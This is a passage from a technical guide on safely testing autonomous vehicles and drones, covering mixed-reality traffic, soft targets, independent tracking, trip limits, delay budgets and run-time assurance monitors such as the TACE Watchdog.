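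They then put Autoware in a real Lincoln and drove it round the empty track among virtual vehicles. The car had similar crashes. In one, a virtual car ran a red light while the Lincoln had a green. The Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. If a professional driver had run the light in a real car, the two cars would have collided.

Other groups now work in much the same way. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how simulated driving tests differ from real ones. Of the 179 that tried to narrow the difference, 28 used a real vehicle on a road or track with partly virtual surroundings, and 21 used mixed reality. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a newer facility that combines a driving simulator with physical robots. In another, described in *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital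 twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026), physical cars, virtual cars and people in a driving simulator interact in real time.

### Simulated jamming in flight

A range can also simulate hazardous signals, such as radio and GPS jamming. CODE was a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to develop drones that cooperate while an enemy jams their radio and GPS. Real GPS jamming could have endangered the aircraft, so for flights at China Lake, California, in April and May 2017, Scheidt and colleagues simulated the jamming with the White Force Network, an extension of the TACE test system. When a drone came too close to a simulated jammer, the network blocked incoming radio messages before the autonomy software could read them, or added a growing error to the GPS position the software received.

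The autopilot, which kept the aircraft flying, still received the true position. This was safer, but it meant that the autonomy's commands could send the drone to the wrong place. If the false data put the drone 300 metres too far east, the autonomy's command would contain that error even if it had found its target some other way, and the autopilot would follow the command using true GPS. The network therefore subtracted the error from each command before it reached the autopilot.

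Other test teams should keep the same separation. False data should reach only the autonomy, while the autopilot, the geofence, the range's tracking and the stop system continue to receive real data. A simulated position error that leaks into the geofence disables it as a safeguard.

The data must also be current, because an autonomous system may otherwise respond to a situation that no longer exists. CODE needed more than 50 updates a second. A ground computer ran the whole scenario, which could include hundreds of participants, and a computer on each drone produced the fast signals for the drone's immediate surroundings. The radio link between them could lose a message but would not deliver one late.

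### What injected data leaves out

Simulated data that bypasses the sensors does not test perception. Liu and Feng wrote that the car could not distinguish simulated vehicles from real ones, but this was true only of its control software, since its cameras and lidar detected an empty road. The same article mentions tree shadows that confuse sensors and manhole covers that look like trucks to radar, neither of which position messages can reproduce.

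In the Autoware tests, Liu and colleagues also bypassed perception and gave the software the exact positions of the vehicles around it, so poor detection did not cause the crashes. Real sensors would probably have raised the crash rate. A test that bypasses perception would also have missed the false lidar readings that led to the MK30 crashes of December 2024.

CODE's next phase had the same limit. Scheidt and colleagues planned to add virtual objects to a drone's list of detected targets after its recognition software had processed the camera data, because drawing realistic images in flight was too complex. An end-to-end AI system may have no such list, in which case its testers must either simulate the raw sensor data or put something physical in front of the sensors.

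Mcity can draw virtual cars into the real camera image. Its digital twin has also simulated camera, lidar, radar and ultrasonic data since March 2025, according to McGuire (2026) in *Mcity Profiles in Innovation*. Both methods test perception, but on artificial input, which Lambertenghi and colleagues say can cause two kinds of error. A simulation that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while a flawed one produces false alarms, so engineers look for faults that the vehicle does not have. False confidence is more dangerous. Realistic images do not rule it out, so a team should also check whether the vehicle behaves the same way in matching real and simulated runs.

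Using a virtual obstacle also removes physical contact and its effects from the test. With a virtual cart, the MK30 test of February 2025 would still have shown the drone descending into the obstacle, but perhaps not the unplanned climb after the impact.

The test vehicle is still real, so it can swerve to avoid a virtual car, leave the road and hit a real tree. Using virtual traffic therefore doesn't justify a smaller buffer.

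### Soft targets that a vehicle can hit

Outside testers usually cannot feed data into a commercial car, so they need something its sensors can detect. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 at Mcity with a dummy car and a dummy child, each on a motorised platform low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The Tesla, running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software, avoided the dummies in all ten cases. Ten cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and all took place at about 20 miles per hour (32 km/h).

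A typical soft car has foam panels under a vinyl skin printed to look like a vehicle. On impact, the panels separate and the test vehicle drives over the platform that carried them. Mobility Engineering's *Soft Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, which relies largely on the manufacturer AB Dynamics, gives a top speed of 80 km/h. AB Dynamics' page for its *Soft Car 360®* describes the body as stable at up to 120 km/h. Smaller platforms carry dummy pedestrians and cyclists and can follow curved paths.

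The target has to arrive at the right moment even though nobody controls the test vehicle's speed. At Mcity, precise GPS receivers on the Tesla and the platform reported both positions. The platform adjusted its own motion, without sending anything to the Tesla, until the distance and speed matched the planned case.

Suppose a car is 40 metres from a crossing point and travelling at 8.9 metres per second. It will arrive in 4.5 seconds, so a dummy moving at 1.5 metres per second should start 6.7 metres from the point. If the car instead drives at 8 metres per second, it arrives half a second later. A dummy that did not adjust would get there while the car was still 4 metres away, and a car that would otherwise have hit it could pass the test. The dummy must stop adjusting when the test case begins, because if it kept matching the car's speed, the car could hit it despite braking correctly.

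Soft targets test the whole vehicle, from sensors to brakes, but only if they look right to every sensor. *Passenger Vehicle Surrogate Test Target Radar Return Repeatability* (Zeits, Nagy and colleagues, 2025), written for the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports how strongly a soft car reflects radar. From behind, the soft car met an international standard in 29 of 30 measurements. Of nine real vehicles, only the hatchback met all of the standard's limits. From behind, a school bus stayed within the limits for 39% of the measured approach with one radar and 51% with the other. The target is therefore a fair stand-in for a small car, but a vehicle that brakes for it may not recognise a bus.

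Pedestrian dummies are less consistent. Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, measured an adult and a child dummy in ten sessions, taking them apart between sessions. When the adult dummy faced one of the radars, its reflection stayed within a set of example limits for the whole approach in nine sessions, but for only 35% of the approach in the remaining session. These figures average three radar heights. With the radar at a single height, as on a car, the lowest figure was 7%. The adult dummy's reflection was much more consistent from the side, so a test with an adult crossing the road is more dependable than one with an adult walking along it. The child dummy's reflection varied between sessions from every direction.

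Damage from repeated impacts seems to affect a soft car's radar return less than one might expect. In *Vehicle Test Device Radar Return Characteristics*, Zeits reported on two soft cars, each struck 50 times by a vehicle at 20 km/h. One stayed within the radar limits throughout. The other failed some checks after 10 impacts, passed them all after 15 and failed again after 40, which suggests that both wear and reassembly may affect the results.

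A project report from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, warned that soft cars may also differ considerably from real ones in their optical properties, which affect cameras and lidar. It added that repeated impacts and reassembly make these properties worse. The European car safety programme Euro NCAP requires the laboratory to verify its targets at the start of each test series. A test range could reasonably repeat the check after a hard impact.

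### Smaller, slower and restrained vehicles

Testers can also make the vehicle itself less dangerous by running the software under test on a surrogate, which is a cheaper or smaller vehicle. CODE used the TigerShark, a light, low-cost drone, and university groups often use model cars. A one-tenth-scale model of a 1.5-tonne car, with the same proportions and materials, weighs 1.5 kilograms.

But the model moves differently from the full-size vehicle. In the earlier buffer calculation, a full-size vehicle braked from 15 metres per second in 22.5 metres. To stop in a tenth of that distance with the same deceleration, the model must drive at 4.7 metres per second. If its software takes half a second to react, the model travels 2.4 metres before braking, equivalent to 24 metres at full scale, while the real car would travel 7.5. The model can reproduce the braking distance or the reaction distance,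 but not both. Lambertenghi and colleagues found only one study among their 235 that investigated whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one. Surrogates are good for finding software errors, but their stopping distances and turning circles are weak evidence of how the real vehicle would move.

Driving the real vehicle slowly avoids the scaling problem. Halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter and reduces the 55-metre buffer calculated earlier for a ground vehicle to 23 metres. But slow runs do not show how the vehicle behaves at higher speeds, and the inconsistent braking that Li and colleagues measured is a good reason not to extrapolate from them. Winged aircraft also need a minimum speed to stay in the air.

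Replacing dangerous cargo with an inert payload removes secondary hazards such as fire, explosion or a chemical leak. The team matches the cargo's weight and fixes the payload so that the vehicle's centre of gravity stays in the same place. The YFQ-42A crash, which involved an autopilot weight-and-balance error, shows why weight and balance must be right. However, a solid block cannot reproduce liquid moving in a tank, and the vehicle still hits just as hard in a collision.

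Nets and tethers limit where a drone can go. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) recommends them for the first real flights, after simulation and before open-field tests. It describes an indoor area at the Harbin Institute of Technology, 7 by 7 metres and 4 metres high, where 16 cameras track the drone. A drone that accelerates and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can reach only about 6 metres per second across such a room. Indoor flights also have no wind and usually no GPS, although outdoor nets let the wind in.

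A tether must be strong enough for the worst case. A 5-kilogram drone flying at 10 metres per second has 250 joules of kinetic energy, so a tether that stops it within half a metre must withstand an average force of 500 newtons, about ten times the drone's weight. The tether also pulls on the drone in normal flight and may tangle in the propellers. But a net or tether works even when the GPS position is wrong.

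### Which hazard to replace first

As in the risk budget, a team should first replace whatever would suffer the worst harm if the vehicle behaved as badly as it could, however unlikely that seems. People on foot usually come first, then people in other vehicles, then anything that could burn or explode. Solid objects come last if hitting them would damage only the equipment.

The team should then choose a substitute that still exercises the function being tested. A virtual person in the yard is enough to test whether a delivery drone chooses a safe place to land. A dummy is better for testing whether the drone can see a person at all, provided that the team has checked how the dummy appears in the drone's sensor data. The other drone in the yard can be real if nobody is beneath it, and a foam box can replace the cart.

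Sometimes no harmless substitute is realistic enough. The team can then split the test into two parts. For example, a real person can walk past the drone while its sensors are on and its propellers are off, and the drone can later fly with a virtual person. This misses faults that appear only when the drone sees and moves at the same time, such as camera blur in a fast turn. If the team later brings back real hazards, it can start with the lowest-ranked ones.

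## Tracking the vehicle and detecting trouble

Even when a vehicle moves only among virtual traffic and soft targets, range staff need to know where it is, where it could be in a few seconds and whether the radio links work. It also helps them to know what the autonomy is about to do.

On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington, D.C. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues cite the flight in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* as a well-known example of a drone leaving its permitted area. They class this kind of failure as potentially catastrophic.

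Range staff can work out where a vehicle could be without knowing its plan. A drone flying at 15 metres per second will be 45 metres ahead in 3 seconds if it keeps its course and speed. If it can accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared in any direction, it will be at most ½ × 4 × 3² = 18 metres from that point. After 6 seconds it could be up to 72 metres from its expected position, because the distance grows with the square of the time. Staff therefore need frequent position updates. If the updates stop, staff must assume the drone could be anywhere in a rapidly growing circle.

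### Finding the position independently

The vehicle's own navigation is the cheapest source of its position, but a safeguard that relies on it shares its errors. Suppose a fault puts the reported position 80 metres west of the true one. A vehicle driving east can then be 20 metres outside the eastern boundary while its navigation places it 60 metres inside. A geofence that uses the same data and triggers within 55 metres of the boundary will not respond.

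According to Dill and colleagues, the geofence in a commercial drone typically shares the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system, so both can fail together.

A separate navigation unit on board avoids much of the problem. *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments* (Scheidt, 2016), a Johns Hopkins University patent, describes a test payload with its own navigation sensors, radio and monitor. The monitor can accept position data only from the payload's sensors, and it keeps working if the vehicle loses radio contact with the ground. The patent reports no tests of the design.

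*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a similar device that NASA has built and flown. It works independently of the drone's autopilot and monitors whether the drone is approaching a boundary. Its main position source combines GPS, an altimeter and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

A second GPS receiver is not fully independent of the first, because buildings can block or reflect the satellite signals to both. Suppose each receiver gives a badly wrong position on one flight in 100. If their faults were unrelated, both would be wrong on one flight in 10,000. If half of each receiver's faults came from GPS problems that affect both, both would be wrong on about one flight in 200. For places with poor GPS reception, NASA therefore added a receiver for Locata, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground.

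Young and colleagues also want the monitor's positioning to perform better than the drone's own. This is sensible for a device that may end a flight, but a less accurate source can still protect people if its errors are unrelated to the drone's and the buffer is large enough to cover them.

Radar and cameras on the ground can still track a vehicle after its power fails, because they don't rely on equipment on board. They become less accurate with distance. A radar with a bearing error of 0.1 degrees misplaces a vehicle by about 9 metres at 5 kilometres and 35 metres at 20 kilometres. Hills and buildings can hide a low-flying drone, and fog can block a camera's view. A warning from the ground also needs a radio link to reach the vehicle. An on-board unit is therefore better for a fast response, with ground tracking as a good check on it.

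In the MK30 crashes of December 2024, a separate altimeter would have shown that each drone was more than 50 metres up when its software registered a landing. But an object falls 66 metres in under 4 seconds, so the reading could have saved the drones only if a monitor had compared it with the landing signal before the propellers stopped.

### Using one map and one clock

Two accurate position sources can appear to disagree if their clocks or maps differ. At 30 metres per second, a clock difference of a tenth of a second looks like a position error of 3 metres.

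ISO 22133, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026), covers communication between a control centre and "test objects" in tests of road vehicles. Test objects include the vehicle under test, soft targets and equipment such as traffic lights. A safety driver may control some of these objects, but the control centre always monitors all of them. On a proving ground, each object reports its position relative to a single origin.

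All objects and the control centre must use GPS time because civil time occasionally gains a leap second, which would look like a 30-metre error for a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second. The standard also rules out uncorrected coordinates in WGS84, the global system that GPS uses, because continental drift moves the ground about 1 centimetre a year in Europe and up to 10 in the Pacific area. At the higher rate, a ten-year-old map would be a metre out.

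ISO recommends a local reference station, which sends GPS corrections to every moving test object. This keeps their measured positions consistent with one another, but a wrong correction would shift them all by the same amount, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Staff can check for this error before the test by parking a vehicle on a surveyed marker and comparing its measured position with the marker's.

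The standard leaves the internal design of test objects to their makers. A vehicle could therefore report its position from the same navigation system that steers it, so a range that follows the standard still needs independent tracking. AstaZero, a Swedish proving ground, has released ATOS, open-source control-centre software that exchanges ISO 22133 messages with test objects and monitors their state.

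### Setting trip limits

A trip limit is the value of a measurement at which a safeguard responds. A range might set limits like these:

| Measurement | Illustrative limit | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 55 metres from the boundary | The vehicle is heading out of the test area |
| Speed | 14 m/s, if the buffer assumes 15 | The vehicle may soon need more room to stop |
| Attitude | A bank of 60 degrees | An aircraft is losing control |
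| Link quality | No valid message for 1 second | A radio or computer is failing |
| Disagreement | 10 metres between two position sources | At least one source is wrong |

The team can find each limit by working backwards from the condition it must prevent. Suppose an aircraft can recover from a bank of up to 90 degrees, can roll at 60 degrees per second, and needs half a second to detect and correct a roll. It can roll another 30 degrees in that time, so the limit should be no higher than 60 degrees. The limits also depend on each other, since a bank that is safe at high altitude may be fatal near the ground. The Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary across many such measurements and check it in real time.

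A position limit should depend on the vehicle's speed, because a fixed distance from the boundary wastes space at low speed and may be too short at high speed. Safeguard continually recalculates two lines inside the boundary. The terminate line is as far from the boundary as the drone could travel after the device ends the flight. The warning line is further in, at that distance multiplied by a factor the operator chooses. For example, a drone that loses power at a height of 30 metres falls for about 2.5 seconds. Without air resistance, it travels 5 metres forward if it was flying at 2 metres per second, or 15 metres at 6 metres per second. With a factor of two, the warnings would come 10 and 30 metres from the boundary.

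The software must also correctly determine which side of a boundary the vehicle is on, which is harder for irregular shapes. Safeguard uses two methods. Ray casting draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how often it crosses the boundary; the drone is inside if the count is odd. The winding number is how many times the boundary goes round the drone, and is zero if the drone is outside. Dill and colleagues compared the code with a mathematical specification on 500 shapes, using 200 test points for each. Where the code and specification disagreed, they checked that the point was very close to an edge.

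In flight tests, Young and colleagues repeatedly flew a drone across the edge of a rectangular area while Safeguard recorded its warnings without controlling anything. Safeguard produced no false alarms and missed no crossings. This is encouraging, but establishing a low miss rate requires many crossings. Even 30 without a miss would be consistent with a true miss rate of almost 10 percent.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

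A tighter limit detects smaller faults but also responds more often to harmless measurement noise. Suppose a range compares two position sources ten times a second during a 20-minute flight, which makes 12,000 comparisons. When both sources work, the difference between them along one axis follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres, so about 95 percent of differences are below 4 metres. A fault then shifts one source by 8 metres:

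| Rule for an alarm | Expected false alarms per flight | Chance that one check detects the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Difference above 6 m | 32 | 84% |
| Difference above 10 m | 0.007 | 16% |
| Difference above 6 m three times in a row | 0.0002 | 60% |

Requiring three readings looks like a good compromise if each error is unrelated to the one before, as the calculation assumes. But a GPS error caused by a nearby building can last for seconds, so three readings within a fifth of a second may all be wrong. The range's operators should therefore set its limits using recordings of real flights at the site, and treat a table like this as a first guess.

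The range should accept some false alarms, because they usually waste test time, while a missed danger may kill someone. But staff tend to ignore warnings or switch them off when too many are false, and a false alarm that cuts an engine destroys the aircraft. Setting separate limits for warning and termination helps because the warning can be sensitive without ending the flight.

When two sources give different positions for the vehicle, neither reading alone shows which is wrong. Until staff find out, they should assume the more dangerous position.

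### Adding up the delay

Every safeguard responds to slightly old information. The worst delay from crossing a limit to an alarm is the sum of several steps. In this illustration, the software averages the last five positions to reduce noise and requires three readings beyond the limit:

| Source of delay | 10 updates a second | 1 update a second |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next update | 0.1 s | 1 s |
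| Averaging five positions | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Waiting for two more confirmations | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Radio latency | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Processing | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Total | 0.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Distance travelled at 15 m/s | 10.5 m | 78 m |

Averaging the vehicle's last five positions adds a delay of two update intervals because, if the vehicle is moving steadily, the average is where it was two updates ago.

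The 55-metre buffer calculated earlier for a ground vehicle allowed 2 seconds between crossing the line and starting to brake. With ten updates a second, 1.3 of those seconds remain to send the stop command and apply the brakes. With one update a second, the total delay grows to 6.5 seconds and the buffer to about 123 metres. Removing the averaging and the extra confirmations would shorten the slower system's delay by 4 seconds, but the false alarms would return.

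Lost messages can make the delay much longer. If a missing update resets the count of confirmations, a poor link may postpone the alarm indefinitely. A cautious rule counts a missing update as a bad one. Designers of software that watches for failed components must also choose how many bad signs to wait for. In QNX, an operating system for embedded computers, the *max_miss* setting defaults to three missed heartbeats in a row.

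Young and colleagues point out that if a pilot has to act, the warning must also allow time for the alert to display and the pilot to respond. The other delays are best measured on the equipment itself. Jiang and colleagues recommend doing this before flight, with the real flight controller and on-board computer connected to a simulated environment. As in the buffer calculation, the team should use the longest delay it finds.

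### Recording what the autonomy is about to do

Position and speed show trouble only once the vehicle has started to move wrongly. Cognitive instrumentation can sometimes reveal it earlier. The Department of Defense uses this term for tools inside the vehicle's autonomy system that record its sensor readings, its internal picture of the surroundings and how it reached its decisions.

Suppose a vehicle driving at 15 metres per second is 150 metres from the geofence's trigger line, and its planned route crosses that line. The geofence will not respond for 10 seconds, but a display of the planned route can show the problem immediately. A change of goal can also be an early sign of trouble, such as a delivery drone selecting the wrong yard.

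Perception mistakes may also be visible. In *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, D'Amico and Young (2018) wrote that the autonomy's "world view" must agree sufficiently with the operator's. Range staff are in a good position to check this because they placed the targets. If a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second does not list a dummy pedestrian 60 metres ahead among its detected objects, staff have 4 seconds to notice and stop the run. A program could compare the list with the known targets faster than staff could.

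After a failure, the same records help engineers tell whether the cause was a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm, too little training data or a broken sensor. Each has a different remedy, but the vehicle's path may look the same in all four cases.

But a range should not depend on these records for safety, because they come from the software under test and can contain its errors. If the software wrongly detects a landing, it will probably record one too. A plan that looks safe now can also change at the next update, possibly too late for the vehicle to stop. The department adds that the records may not be enough to make AI components understandable. An end-to-end system may have no separate goal or list of objects to record.

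The vehicle also produces more data than it can transmit. One uncompressed high-definition colour camera at 30 frames a second produces about 190 megabytes a second, or more than 220 gigabytes in 20 minutes. The vehicle therefore has to store most of the data on board and transmit a summary, which may omit important details. Recording also uses computing time and can change how the software behaves, so the team should keep the recording load the same in every test.

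Staff can still safely use the records as a reason to end a run early, such as when they show a planned route through the boundary. Staff should never loosen a trip limit because a plan looks harmless.

### Displays and logs

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a test user interface that lets testers create scenarios, inject faults, watch the vehicle's performance and take manual control. The interface can also include emergency stop buttons and limits on who can use each control. Combining these functions is convenient, but injected faults must not reach the safety display.

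A good safety display puts the vehicle's independently measured position, the area it could reach in the next few seconds and the current trip limits on one map. The vehicle's own position estimate and planned route should look clearly different from these. The display should also show how old the data is. If the picture freezes for 3 seconds, a drone flying at 30 metres per second may be 90 metres from its marker.

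Staff also need to see what the monitor is doing. In Scheidt's design, the ground station receives the vehicle's remaining margin before each limit and a history of the monitor's actions and their causes. Ancel et al. (2022) describe a later NASA design in which the on-board automation shows the remote pilot what the independent monitor is observing and any contingency action that may follow. Ancel et al. (2024) report flight tests of a system that also assesses risk in real time and can carry out a contingency action automatically or through the pilot. This information gives the pilot time to prepare and makes a sudden manoeuvre by the safeguard less confusing.

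The logs should include the independently measured position, the vehicle's own position estimate, all commands, the state of the links, every alarm and the limits in force at the time. Keeping one copy on board and another on the ground protects the data if the vehicle crashes or a link is lost. Jiang and colleagues recommend replaying recorded flights through new software to check that an update has not introduced faults. A range can also replay old flights to test a tighter trip limit, counting the false alarms it would have caused and measuring how much sooner it would have detected each real fault.

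## Automatic monitors that take control

A person may take too long to respond to an alarm, so a range can give a monitor the authority to act by itself. This is run-time assurance, the design that Hobbs and colleagues analysed on paper for the Have Leash flight test. It has four parts:

1. An unverified controller, such as a neural network, steers the vehicle in normal operation.
2. A trusted monitor checks the vehicle's state, or the commands on their way to the autopilot, against fixed limits.
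3. A backup manoeuvre, such as levelling off, braking or turning round, brings the vehicle to a safe state.
4. A handover rule sets when the backup manoeuvre replaces the controller's commands, and when the controller may have control back.

The best-known system of this kind in service protects human pilots. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, cites the F-35 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as an example. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a system tracks the terrain and the aircraft's path. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot is the unverified controller here, and the system works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

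In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) find the evidence for run-time assurance in aviation compelling, but they doubt that it transfers easily to AI. Civil aviation grades how rigorously engineers must develop a function, from level A, the strictest, to level E. A monitor developed to level A can allow the function it guards to be developed only to level C. For an AI function, the AI must reach level C, the monitor must detect all of the AI's failures under all conditions, and no AI failure may disable the monitor. Engineers can meet the last requirement by isolating the monitor, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the other two.

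A test range's monitor can be less capable than an airliner's, because it only has to detect AI failures that are about to break a safety limit. It doesn't have to catch a drone photographing the wrong building, for example, since that mistake hurts nobody. The range also has a cleared area around the vehicle in case the monitor fails, which an airliner over a city does not.

The Department of Defense describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy software, meaning that the wrapper always responds to the same inputs in the same way. It accepts any algorithm that meets its interface, however complex, so a test range can keep the same monitor while developers change their software every week.

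### The safe set

A monitor has to act while the backup manoeuvre can still prevent a violation. The safe set consists of all states from which the backup manoeuvre keeps the vehicle within every limit. A state includes everything that affects where the vehicle goes next, such as its position, speed, heading and bank angle.

In symbols, let *h(x)* be a number that is zero or positive when a vehicle in state *x* is within its limits, such as its distance from a fence. Let *x(t)* be the state *t* seconds after the backup manoeuvre starts from *x*. Let *B* be a set of states in which the backup manoeuvre can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, such as standing still inside the fence. The safe set *S* is then:

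*S = { x : h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T, and x(T) is in B }*

Here *T* is how far ahead the monitor looks. Without the condition about *B*, a vehicle could pass the check and still cross the fence just after those *T* seconds. Singletary and colleagues reduce the test to one number, called the margin here. It is the smaller of the lowest value that *h* reaches during the manoeuvre and a similar measure of how far inside *B* the vehicle ends up. The margin is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge.

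A ground vehicle at distance *d* from the boundary and speed *v*, braking in a straight line at *a*, stops with *d* − *v*² ÷ (2*a*) to spare. At 15 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from the boundary, it is already outside the safe set, even though it has not broken any limit. At 9 metres per second it would need only 8.1 metres and would still be inside the safe set.

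The definition does not depend on the autonomy, so the designers have to know how the vehicle moves during the backup manoeuvre, but not what the autonomy will do before it. If the vehicle starts inside the safe set and begins the backup manoeuvre by the time it reaches the edge, it stays inside, as long as it moves as the designers assumed.

The safe set is usually smaller than it could be, because it depends on the chosen backup manoeuvre. If that manoeuvre is braking, the set excludes states in which the vehicle can no longer stop before a fence but might still be able to swerve. A better backup manoeuvre would enlarge the set but would be harder to check.

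### When an aircraft must turn away from a fence

An aircraft that reaches a geofence usually has to turn, since it can't stop. In a level turn, the sideways part of the wings' lift pulls the aircraft round. At speed *V* and bank angle φ, with *g* for gravity, the turn radius is:

*R = V² ÷ (g × tan φ)*

At 100 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the turn radius is 10,000 ÷ (9.81 × 1.73), or about 590 metres. An aircraft flying straight at the fence travels one radius towards it before its path runs parallel to the fence. If detecting the danger and rolling into the turn take 2 seconds, the aircraft covers another 200 metres, so the response must begin about 790 metres from the fence. At 200 metres per second, the radius is four times as large and the response must begin about 2,750 metres away.

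A steeper bank tightens the turn but puts more load on the wings. At 75 degrees and 100 metres per second, the turn radius falls to about 270 metres, while the load rises from 2 to 3.9 times the aircraft's weight.

Wind blowing toward the fence adds to the distance the aircraft needs to turn away. The quarter turn at 100 metres per second lasts about 9 seconds, so with the 2-second delay a wind of 15 metres per second carries the aircraft about 170 metres closer to the fence. A complete reversal leaves the aircraft two turn radii, or nearly 1,200 metres, to one side of its original path. In a corner, turning away from one fence can take the aircraft through another, so the monitor has to check which direction has room to turn.

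These distances can use up a small range. Suppose a test area is 4 kilometres square and the monitor triggers at a fixed 790 metres from every side. The aircraft can then use only 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres, just over a third of the area. At 200 metres per second, it would have no room.

A monitor that takes account of the heading wastes much less airspace. If the aircraft approaches the fence at a shallow angle of 30 degrees, the turn brings it only about 80 metres closer and the 2-second delay another 100, so the monitor can wait until the aircraft is about 180 metres away before taking control. A safe set therefore allows the aircraft to fly closer to the fence than a fixed line would, but the monitor must know the heading as well as the position.

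### Switching, filtering and blending

Under the simplest handover rule, the monitor passes every command unchanged until the vehicle nears the edge of the safe set, then switches to the backup manoeuvre. This rule is easy to understand and check, but it interrupts whatever the vehicle was doing.

A filter changes each command only as much as safety requires. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, designed one that keeps an aircraft away from both fences and other aircraft. A control barrier function is a version of *h* for which some available command can always stop the value from falling too fast. At each moment, the filter picks the command closest to the autonomy's that satisfies:

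*rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)*

The function α sets how quickly the vehicle may use up its remaining distance. It is zero when *h* is zero, so at the limit the vehicle may not move any closer.

Suppose that *h* is a ground vehicle's distance from a fence in metres and α(*h*) is 0.5 × *h*. The filter then limits the vehicle's approach speed, in metres per second, to half that distance. If the autonomy commands 15 metres per second, the filter changes nothing until the vehicle is 30 metres away. It allows 10 metres per second at 20 metres and 5 at 10 metres, so the vehicle slows down without ever reaching the fence.

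But when this rule first takes effect, it requires a deceleration of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 metres per second squared, and the vehicle in the earlier example can brake at only 5. Replacing 0.5 with 0.3 reduces the requirement to 4.5, but the vehicle must then start to slow 50 metres from the fence. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their filter assumes unlimited control, and that simply capping its commands would lose the formal guarantee. They tuned it to give reasonable commands and tested it only in simulation.

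Guardrails, the system that Singletary and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by starting from a backup manoeuvre that the vehicle can actually perform. It then blends the two sets of commands:

*command = (1 − λ) × desired command + λ × backup command*

The blending parameter λ rises smoothly from near 0 far inside the safe set to 1 at its edge. The designers set it to *e* raised to the power −β × margin, where β controls how late the system steps in. Suppose that the margin is in seconds, β is 1 per second, a pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees per second towards the fence, and the backup manoeuvre commands the same rate away from it:

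| Margin | λ | Resulting roll rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.05 | 18° per second towards the fence |
| 1 s | 0.37 | 5° per second towards the fence |
| 0.2 s | 0.82 | 13° per second away from it |
| 0 s | 1 | 20° per second away from it |

A switch is usually the better choice for testing an unpredictable vehicle. The autonomy alone controls the vehicle until the switch triggers, so engineers can tell which system's behaviour they are measuring. With a filter or a blend, the safety system partly determines the path, which may make a poor autopilot look competent. Blending is more useful when the vehicle must stay close to a limit for a long time, because a switch would keep interrupting the test. When blending, the team should record the desired and final commands separately.

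### TACE, a monitor for test ranges

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland developed TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments) for US military ranges. The simulated jamming in the CODE flights used an extension of it. Its monitor, the Watchdog, is on board the vehicle, between the autonomy and the autopilot.

In normal operation, TACE passes the autonomy's commands to the autopilot and sends the aircraft's position, speed and orientation back to the autonomy. If the aircraft breaks a rule, the Watchdog cuts off the autonomy and commands the autopilot itself. People on the ground can still fly the aircraft over its ordinary radio link.

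The test director decides before the test what the rules are and what should happen when the vehicle breaks each one. Lutz and colleagues describe rules of four types:

- The aircraft must stay inside the test area and out of any no-go zones.
- It must keep a minimum distance from other aircraft.
- It must respect its own limits, such as a maximum bank angle.
- It must keep its radio link to the ground.

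The monitor can fly the aircraft back into the test area, avoid the other aircraft, or circle at a safe point chosen beforehand. The test director then decides whether to repeat the scenario, change it or move on to another. This saves a lot of test time compared with ending the flight.

According to *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015), the test director or range safety officer can also add or change boundaries during a flight. They should do so cautiously, and preferably only to tighten a limit, because nobody has had time to check the new rule.

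The Watchdog works without the radio link. When the link is up, TACE sends safety messages first, so an emergency stop command waits for at most one message already in transmission.

#### The early trials

The trials of the 2010s used small aircraft, and the first flights took place at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in 2014 and 2015. The test team wrote scenarios that led the autonomous software to break rules on boundaries, distance from other vehicles and bank angle. The team also checked that people on the ground could take control at any time. Scheidt and colleagues reported that the on-board system could prevent unsafe actions, but their paper doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

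A demonstration at the Navy's Atlantic Test Range followed in 2016. The range needed help guiding uncrewed aircraft through a corridor between two restricted areas. It adopted only the geofence part of TACE and ran it on the ground as an aid for the aircraft's operator, because it did not want an extra processor on the aircraft. The resulting system, GUARDIAN, showed that the geofence software was useful, but it did not test a monitor taking control.

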